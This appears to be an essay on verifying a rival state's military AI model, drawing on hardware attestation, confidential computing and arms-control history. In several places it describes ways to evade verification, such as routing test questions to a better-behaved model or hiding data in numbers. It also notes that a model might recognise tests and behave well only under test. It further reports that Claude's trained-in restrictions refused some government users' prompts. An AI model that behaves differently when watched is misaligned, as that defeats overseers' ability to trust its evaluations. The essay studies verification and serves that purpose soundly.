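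When people do the grading, the record contains only their grades. It can prove that Lantern learned from exactly those grades, but it can't prove that the graders followed the specification when they preferred a bold plan to a cautious one. To check that, Estmark would have to examine a sample of the graded answers, using its own inspectors or an AI system that both states trust.

### Which model is running

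*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three conditions for a trustworthy test of a rival's model. The test must examine the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure what it is supposed to measure.

They consider the first condition solved in principle. The machine that runs the test computes a hash of the model's weights and of the code that runs them, then signs the hash with a secret key stored in the chip to produce an attestation. The machines at Norvia's general staff produce one too, and if the hashes match, those machines are running the model that the inspectors tested.

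The hash has to cover everything that shapes the answers. Baker and colleagues describe a cheat in which the code passes safety-related questions to a better-behaved model. The main model's weights would be as declared, so a hash of the weights alone would not reveal the switch, or a change to the standing instructions.

The hashes stop matching as soon as Norvia updates Lantern. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-evident version history. This history could prove that the running model descends from the tested one and that Norvia has made only limited changes. But limited changes could still alter Lantern's dispositions, so Estmark would want to repeat some of its tests after each update.

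Estmark could also check the answers. Norvia would commit to every prompt and answer by hash, and the trusted facility would later rerun some of the prompts on the declared model to see whether the answers match. If 300 randomly chosen answers all matched, Estmark could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that less than about 1% of all the answers came from another model. To catch Norvia switching to a bolder model only in crises, Estmark could request specific answers, such as the advice Lantern gave on the night of a border incident. But those are the prompts Norvia would least want to take to a shared facility.

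### Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs

Confidential computing is a chip feature that lets two parties use their secret data in one computation without showing it to each other. Norvia sends Lantern's encrypted weights, and Estmark sends its encrypted test questions. Both can read the testing program beforehand. The chip decrypts the files in a protected area, runs only the approved program and releases a signed result, which can be as short as "pass" or "fail".

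UK AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. The main obstacle for large models was that they need many chips at once, while in 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart, the feature worked on only one NVIDIA H100 chip at a time. By mid-2025 NVIDIA was advertising that its next generation of chips, Blackwell, could run the feature across large clusters at close to normal speed.

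A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of the inspected state's chips. Norvia could use one to prove that the committed version of Lantern gave a certain answer, without revealing anything else about the weights. Norvia's computers would express the calculation as an enormous system of equations and produce a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. Estmark could check the proof on its own computer.

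The difficulty is the amount of computing needed to produce the proof. Harack and colleagues call this burden enormous and the method impractical at scale, and they doubt that it can answer every question an agreement might raise. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, expect it to remain limited to fairly narrow uses without a breakthrough. Even if the proof were easy to produce, it would cover only the committed weights, so Estmark would still need a way to know that Norvia had installed them.

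| Method | What it can prove | Cost for a large model | What Estmark has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing samples | The declared data and code produced the declared checkpoints | The share of training repeated | The machines that repeat it |
| Attestation | A machine loaded this code and these weights | Small | The chip's secret key and the software that computes the hash |
| Confidential computing | An agreed test of hidden weights gave this result | Close to normal speed on newer chips, according to NVIDIA | The design and physical security of the chip |
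| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave this output | Too high except for narrow uses | The mathematics and its own computer |

### Why shared chips are the hard part

If Norvia extracts the secret key from one of its own chips, it can sign false attestations about what the chip is running. Such keys have often been poorly protected. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products of this kind. NVIDIA doesn't design the confidential computing on its H100 chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and Norvia would keep the chips in its own buildings for years.

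Rivals also have to worry about who made the chip. China might suspect that an American chip leaks Chinese secrets, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese chip will sign whatever Beijing wants. Inspectors can strip a chip down and scan it layer by layer, but this destroys the chip, and a modern one can have up to 100 layers. They could take apart a random sample, but they would still have to show separately that the design itself contains no hidden function.

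Security flaws built into the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A possible way around this is to leave the AI chip untrusted and put a simpler, trusted processor beside it. Ammann helped develop one such proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). The processor would monitor the data entering and leaving the AI chip and could block forbidden computations. The chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. The design would be public, and changing the rules would require agreement among several parties. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

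A simple processor is easier to trust partly because it doesn't need the newest production technology. Harack and colleagues point out that rivals could make such devices together in older factories. It would be much harder to get NVIDIA or Huawei to open production of its best chips to a foreign government.

### A data centre both sides can check

Harack and colleagues propose running the recomputation and the secret tests in a neutral data centre that both states inspect and monitor, preferably in a third country. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both states' agreement. Each state might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines if someone attacked the building.

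They also suggest encrypting a newly trained model with two keys, one from each state, until it has passed the checks. Norvia then couldn't deploy Lantern early, and because it had already paid for the training, it would have good reason to clear up any doubts. But Estmark would be able to hold back a rival's model, which Norvia might never accept.

If the automated tests gave an unclear answer, human inspectors could examine the files inside the facility and report a single yes or no. This has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments read source code in controlled rooms. But inspectors would remember what they saw and could reveal it later. Harack and colleagues consider making inspectors live in isolation for years afterwards, though they think this would be unworkable in most cases.

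The facility also faces a milder version of the chip problem. To repeat Norvia's training closely, it needs the same kind of chips that Norvia used, and Estmark may not trust them. Norvia could convert its code to run on Estmark's chips, but the results might match only approximately. Software that imitates Norvia's chips would avoid the problem, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said it would cost roughly 10,000 times as much. The facility would also have to keep out the best hackers of both states, and Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to the security problems this raises.

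### Watching the boundary instead

Other proposals monitor the cables and leave Norvia's chips alone. In one version that Harack and colleagues describe, network equipment that both states have inspected records the traffic into and out of the data centre, or between large blocks of machines inside it. Norvia keeps the recording and Estmark receives only hashes of it. Norvia can later reveal the recorded traffic in the neutral data centre, where machines check it against the hashes and test whether the computations followed the rules. Both states have to trust the network equipment, but not Norvia's AI chips.

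One draft design avoids shared electronics. A glass splitter divides the light in the fibre-optic cable, so each state receives the same signal on its own equipment. Estmark's computer sits in Norvia's building and hashes all outgoing data. It may send Estmark only a running number, the hash and its own signature, and Norvia passes these on after checking that they contain nothing else. Estmark then names the answers it wants to audit, and each state's computer repeats the calculations that produced them in a sealed room.

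Boundary monitoring works better for a finished model answering questions than for training. During training, many chips exchange data constantly, and most of that data never leaves the building. Baker and colleagues calculate that the data passing a single tap inside a cluster would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Estmark could store only samples, and nobody has worked out how to use them to confirm that the machines ran only the declared program. Newer training methods split the work among groups of chips that exchange data only occasionally, which might let inspectors check one group at a time.

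Even with complete records of the traffic, Norvia could hide information in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like noise. The monitoring equipment can also expose Norvia's secrets. For example, power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip that is using confidential computing, so Norvia would have reason to allow only much coarser readings.

### Six layers and how ready they are

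Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The human layers also strengthen the technical ones, because people have to carry out the cheating. Changing a chip's design normally requires several people's approval and leaves a paper trail. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. But a violation might involve only a few carefully chosen people, and the number who need to know could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

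Prototypes of the technical layers exist, but they are small. In 2023, developers released a limited open-source tool for certifying which code and data had produced a model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in 2026, describes two newer projects. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices on racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes its negative findings too. The paper partly describes Amodo's own product and gives no results for either project. Both projects also use only a few racks, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips.

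Published estimates of readiness are cautious. One of the latest is the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | November 2024 | Proof that the trained, tested and deployed models are the same: one to four years. Interviews and whistleblower programmes: under a year |
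| Baker and colleagues | July 2025 | Human layers usable at short notice. Technical layers probably open to evasion until research makes substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues | July 2025 | Rules on computing in data centres: not verifiable yet, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| MIRI | March 2026 | Minimal tools for secure evaluations likely soon. Existing chips may not withstand attacks by states |

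MIRI's estimate largely repeats the 2024 report, so it is weak evidence that anything has changed. The estimate by Harack and colleagues depends on "serious effort", which had barely begun when they wrote. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. More support may be coming. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to back work on tools for pacing AI development.

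### What a perfect proof would leave open

If every part of this worked, Norvia could prove that it had followed the agreed recipe and that its general staff was running the model the inspectors had examined, but not that the recipe produces the intended values. All the hashes would still match if Lantern had learned to behave well only when tested.

Baker and colleagues make a similar point about technical rules in general. Even after a state verifies that a model scores below a limit on a risk test, it still needs a separate argument that the test addresses the actual danger. Scher and Thiergart think making tests secure involves a set of mostly narrow technical problems, while making them effective requires a long scientific effort. They advise against relying on current evaluations to establish how a model tends to behave.

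A verified training record could help with that scientific work. Investigators in the neutral data centre could test Lantern's earlier checkpoints to find out when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. They could then repeat part of the fine-tuning without the data they suspect and see whether the behaviour disappears.

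## Which arms-control practices carry over, and which fail?

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they had to verify limits on weapons that neither would let the other examine closely. They succeeded with some weapons and failed with others, partly for reasons that also apply to Norvia's model Lantern.

### What inspectors could count

The nuclear treaties mostly limited large objects that stayed put or took years to build. Yan and Glaser (2015) explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the United States and Russia counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. Satellites could photograph silos and shipyards without anyone's permission. Seismometers in other countries could detect a large underground nuclear test, though a small one might look like an earthquake.

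Data exchange made the counts more reliable. Under New START, the last treaty to limit both the US and Russian arsenals, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year and reported changes in between. Every missile had an identifying number. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to compare a base with the list, so a false entry had to escape detection by inspectors as well as satellites.

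*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that nuclear treaties left non-strategic warheads, such as those on short-range missiles, outside formal verification. Inspection also depended on each state's continued consent. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

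Inspectors have nothing comparable to count when they verify a model's values. Estmark can photograph Norvia's data centres and estimate their power use, but a version of Lantern that always offers de-escalation needs the same chips, buildings and electricity as one that never does. If Norvia retrains Lantern to be bolder, the change will not produce a signal that Estmark can detect from a distance, as a nuclear test produces seismic waves.

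In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and discusses three of them in detail. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible because nobody has to consent to it. Fuller voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low one because no international body has the power to demand it. The ratings cover how easy each tool would be to set up, not how often it would catch a cheater. Of the three, only voluntary reports might cover a model's dispositions, and the developer would choose what went into them.

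The IAEA's practice of combining sources carries over better. The agency compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what outsiders report. Estmark could likewise compare Norvia's specification with test results, leaked logs and former employees' accounts.

Nuclear accounting also relies on the fact that when a kilogram of plutonium leaves a store, the store has a kilogram less and the missing kilogram has to be somewhere else. But Norvia can copy Lantern onto a portable drive and still have the original, so an inventory could account for every chip in a data centre and every declared copy of Lantern without ruling out another copy elsewhere.

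### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Checking an individual warhead is harder than counting missiles, because the measurements that would prove it genuine could also reveal its design. Researchers have developed two main approaches.

In an attribute check, the two states agree on a few unclassified properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and an instrument reports only whether the object has them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that an owner who knows the threshold also knows how much material it can remove and still pass.

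A template check compares the object with a reference warhead that both states accept as genuine. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, that matches objects using only 16 numbers from their gamma radiation.

To keep such data from the inspectors, designers have proposed an information barrier, a device that processes the measurements internally and shows only a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspector might use the device to steal the secret data, while the owner might rig it to pass a fake warhead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) concludes that a barrier moves the verification problem from the warhead to the barrier. Rivals face much the same problem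 with AI chips that run secret tests on hidden weights.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding this by never recording the secret. In their illustration, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing that number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts a large random number of marbles in each bucket, using the same number for both buckets of a pair.
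2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number.

Bob learns only a total, which includes a random number he doesn't know. Alice could rig one pair to hide a difference between the bags, but Bob would leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten. If he made her go through the procedure three times, her chance of escaping detection would be one in 1,000.

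In the warhead version, neutrons that have passed through the object replace the marbles, and detectors replace the buckets. The owner sets two detectors to the same secret starting value. One then measures the reference warhead, and the other measures the object under inspection. Suppose each detector counts from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0. If both start at 5 and each object adds 4, both show

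(5 + 4) mod 8 = 1

The inspector sees that the readings match, but can't learn anything about the warhead from a reading of 1 without knowing the starting value. In simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. The three researchers published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a demonstration that compared real objects without any electronics in the measurement. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have since built on this work, so both countries have expertise in it.

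### The same checks on a secret model

Matching is easier with models than with warheads. Two warheads of the same type differ slightly in manufacture, but two copies of Lantern are identical, and comparing their hashes can confirm this. The proposed data exchange for warheads combines an American and a Russian hash function so that neither state has to depend on the other's cryptography. The United States and China could exchange hashes of models in the same way.

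A reference that both states trust is harder to obtain. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls this an open question for warheads, and every template measurement depends on having such a reference. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes.

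Estmark could similarly visit Norvia's general staff without warning and take the hash of the model running there. But removing a warhead from a missile is slow, heavy work, while Norvia's technicians could load another model while the inspectors were still at the gate. Estmark would learn more from a continuous signed record of what the machine had run over the previous months, if it could trust the hardware that made it.

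A match also proves less about a model than about a warhead. Inspectors under a treaty that counts warheads need only confirm that an object is a warhead of the declared type, whereas Estmark wants to know what Lantern would do in a crisis.

An attribute check comes closer to answering the question. The two states might agree, for example, that Lantern must stop in 99% of shutdown tests. Norvia would then know exactly what to train for, just as a warhead's owner knows how much plutonium it can remove and still pass. Lantern might also recognise the tests and behave better in them, whereas plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it.

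### Why states refuse the monitoring they need

Even a reliable check would need Norvia's consent. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation of why states so often withhold it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Arming is expensive, so rivals could often do better by agreeing on limits.
2. A state will keep to the limits only if cheating is likely enough to bring punishment.
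3. A state can always make its arming visible enough by giving inspectors sufficient access.
4. That access may also reveal other things, such as how to attack a base.
5. Beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting what it learned than from keeping the agreement, so the inspected state will refuse to go that far.
6. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, no agreement is possible.

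Their mathematical model makes the need for monitoring precise. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, a state will keep the agreement when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces new weapons in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the joint benefit of the agreement, which the other side can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, since the weapons become known once they exist. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

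With λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, monitoring has to catch at least a third of the efforts that haven't yet succeeded. If the weapons were worth 100 instead of 50, it would have to catch 89%. If the most access the state can safely give would let monitoring catch half, an agreement is possible in the first case but not the second.

In one case from the history that Coe and Vaynman examine, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security service that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Estmark could make the same mistake if it treated Norvia's refusal to open Lantern as proof of guilt.

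Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see being built. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how badly prepared it was ("the bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty called it).

Negotiators sometimes found a narrower way to inspect. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. It later proposed inspecting only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without exposing technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than endanger it.

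Auditors with a model's weights find some hidden behaviours and miss others, so for some claims about Lantern there may be no level of access that guarantees cheating would be detected, even if Norvia had no other secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that enough access can guarantee detection, as enough inspectors could have watched every relevant building in Iraq. Giving access to the weights is also unusually dangerous.

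### How models compare with other technologies

The trade-off between transparency and security is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute this to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else the monitoring would expose. They assessed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

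| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s. Best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft. Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. Intrusive inspections that reveal little else | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. A "dead zone" for agreement |

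A technology's suitability for arms control can change over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, and talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were on large open launch pads. The superpowers agreed to limit missiles in 1972, in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the growing difference between the two kinds of rocket. If the second explanation is right, a state's choices about how it builds and deploys a technology can matter as much as its rival's ability to observe it.

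Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and model values are an especially difficult case. A restrained Lantern and a bold one could have the same number of weights, run on the same machine, and differ only by a short round of fine-tuning. Estmark would have to distinguish between two military models that do the same job, which is harder than telling a warship from a cargo ship. If Norvia also used Lantern for translation, programming and intelligence analysis, an inspection could expose secrets in all of those areas. Inspecting a model that only planned for crises would expose fewer subjects, but they would be among Norvia's most secret. Only open-weight models avoid this problem, since Estmark can test them at home.

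In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, whereas inspecting a widely used AI model could reveal a great deal about its armed forces and companies. They also expect that developers could convert civilian AI to military use in hours rather than months.

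They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks, special chips or isolated networks. They argue that each member benefits when rivals can't disguise military systems as civilian ones, but they say this could work only if a secret lead in AI would be brief and bring no overwhelming advantage.

Such watermarks might help Estmark work out which machines run Norvia's military models. But a watermark would show only that Lantern was military, not whether it would offer de-escalation. Norvia could also leave the watermark off any model it wanted to hide.

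### Who decides what is adequate?

Two governments can agree on what an inspection would detect and still disagree on whether that is enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Because some underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes, inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

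To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them were secret tests, and a visit always revealed the truth. Three random visits would have a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seismologists could improve these estimates, but they couldn't determine whether a 55% chance was enough, because that depends on how much an undetected test would help the cheater and what the cheater would lose if caught.

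Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows how politicians can use real technical uncertainty. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that would make this easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides had valid technical points, but neither could derive its preferred standard of verification from them.

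Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. In their view, hawks can block agreements because thorough inspections would be dangerous to accept. If a state could safely allow such inspections, its rival's hawks would have much less to object to. The two accounts are compatible, but their remedies differ. Better inspection technology might solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, but it wouldn't settle an argument about how much risk to accept.

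In 1988 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. This standard works well for missiles, which take months or years to build in large numbers. But Norvia could fine-tune Lantern within hours, so Estmark might have almost no time to respond even if it detected the change the same day.

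The states would also have to agree on which violations are significant. Suppose Lantern omits the de-escalation option in 1% of staged crises. Norvia might argue that its human officers omit it more often, while a senator in Estmark might reply that one omission in a real crisis would be enough to matter. With more testing, they could confirm whether the rate was 1%, but they would still disagree about whether that rate was acceptable.

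### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a pact in which the United States and China would declare and monitor very large training runs. The records that reveal a forbidden run could also reveal how often a laboratory experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. Better analysis would let the rival extract more of these secrets from the same records, including ones it had stored for years.

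A state that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more intrusive access. Each time this cycle repeats, an agreement becomes harder to reach.

The same could happen with tests of Lantern. Suppose Estmark may submit any imaginary crisis and is told only whether Lantern recommended a strike. If Lantern starts recommending strikes at a certain level of losses, ten well-chosen questions could locate that level among 1,000 possibilities, since each answer halves the range (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Estmark would then know the level of losses at which Lantern was likely to advise Norvia's planners to attack, even without access to Lantern's weights.

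Better monitoring has also made agreements possible. Satellites helped with SALT I, and the sensor at the missile factory helped with the INF Treaty. Both gave the inspecting state the information it needed and exposed little else. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a new tool helps if it makes cheating easier to catch at a level of access the inspected state can accept, but does harm if it mainly lowers the level of access that state considers safe.

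Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. For Lantern, the two states might agree on a large pool of crises, let a machine draw some at random and release only the overall pass rate. Estmark could no longer search for the exact point where the advice changes, but it would also learn less about any particular danger. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a determined state.

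He also recommends testing claims about evasion against threat models agreed in advance, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. That would make it harder for opponents to present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. Sensitive tests could go to a panel that both states trust. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent, having spent two decades developing methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Verification work on AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial joint experiments.

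Daley's proposals would slow the loop but not end it, because monitoring the monitors can also leak information. His pact also covers computing, which inspectors can measure. A pact on values would start with more uncertainty, which would give domestic opponents more grounds to object.

### Promises that nobody could check

States have also made promises about purposes, intentions and software, which are closer to a promise about a model's values.

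The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The purpose matters because, as Daley notes, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The convention has no standing body of inspectors. Later talks to add verification failed, partly over commercial secrets, export controls and research on biological defence.

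The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible for years. The best evidence came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed.

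The convention therefore failed to stop the largest known biological weapons programme. But because of it, no state now openly claims a right to such weapons, and London and Washington had a standard to hold Moscow to once the defectors revealed the programme. A published specification for Lantern could give Estmark a similar standard, but the Soviet case shows that the wait for a defector can last more than 15 years.

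In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. The United States and China made a similar promise in 1998. Neither agreement included any checks, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The pledge with Russia was a friendly gesture with one practical benefit, which was that the United States set its missiles to fall in the open ocean if launched by accident. A model's standing instructions are much like a missile's target setting, because the owner can change either quickly and a rival cannot see it.

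China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, but few in NATO believed it. After the Cold War, East German archives revealed Warsaw Pact plans for early nuclear use, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

China's conduct gave its pledge more support. For decades China had a small arsenal and kept most warheads apart from their missiles, so a surprise attack would have required preparations that a rival might notice. That support is weakening as China builds more missiles and keeps part of its force at higher readiness.

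Norvia could support its promises about Lantern in the same way, by keeping the model physically disconnected from the systems that launch weapons. The 2024 and 2026 pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would also be more credible if they came with arrangements that a rival could observe.

### Which practices transfer

Most of the failures in the table below have one of three causes: anyone who has a model's file can copy it while leaving the original in place, the developer can change the model within hours, and the model may behave differently when inspected.

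| Arms-control practice | Does it transfer to model values? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an object to a trusted reference | Yes, for identity | Hashes are more exact than radiation measurements, but a match doesn't show how the model behaves |
| Comparing declarations, inspections and outside sources | Yes | A cheater has to keep several kinds of evidence consistent |
| Protecting insiders who report violations | Yes | People carry out most deceptions, though a small secret team may stay silent for years |
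| Satellite surveillance | In part | It can find large data centres, but not show which models they run |
| Exchanging inventories | In part | States can count chips, but a list of models can't rule out another copy |
| Surprise inspections | In part | Norvia can swap a model in minutes, so inspectors also need a trustworthy record of earlier use |
| Information barriers | In part | They can hide the weights, but both states have to trust the device |
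| Attribute checks with a pass mark | In part | Norvia can train for the test, and the model may recognise it |
| Accounting for missing material | No | Copying a model leaves the original in place |
| Detecting violations from a distance | No | Retraining or new instructions need not produce any signal outside the building |
| Relying on slow rearmament for warning time | No | Fine-tuning can change a model within hours |
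| Promises about purpose or intent, without checks | No, as verification | They set a standard for judging later evidence, but provide almost none themselves |

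## Can any of this reach military and secret systems?

Nearly every method described so far depends on Norvia declaring the model that Estmark wants to check. But Norvia has the best reason to leave undeclared the models Estmark fears most, such as one that drafts war plans. The fifth claim, that no undeclared model does the work that matters, is therefore hardest to test for military systems.

Counting chips might expose a secret attempt to train a leading model from scratch, but it would probably miss a secret variant of an existing one. Retraining Qwen3.5-397B cost about $450,000. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that buys 225,000 chip-hours, or a little over nine days on 1,000 chips. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips, since its weights fit on two servers with eight H100s each. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors accounted for 99.9% of them, the missing 1,000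 would be enough to retrain the model and run it.

### How a military version differs

Norvia's developers could fine-tune Lantern on classified plans and on the answers that staff officers prefer. They could also leave the weights unchanged and alter the standing instructions or remove the public version's filters and monitors. The general staff would then connect Lantern to its own databases and tools, so even an unaltered copy would face situations that no public user could create.

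Estmark can still test the public Lantern to learn what Norvia started from, and habits that Norvia had no reason to change may survive. But Estmark is asking about the habits that matter in war, such as when Lantern refuses a task or how readily it recommends force, and Norvia is most likely to have changed those.

Governments rarely publish how their versions of AI models differ from commercial ones, but a lawsuit revealed the details for Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. It can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The Pentagon's usage policy also permitted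 offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The difference became visible in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial model and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The lawsuit arose from a disagreement over how the US military could use Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either use.

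On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the exclusion, which he formalised on 3 March.

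The government relied on two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under one of the laws was arbitrary. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority accepted that restrictions trained into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, could be a security risk. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) recounts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing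 that the law did not authorise the exclusion.

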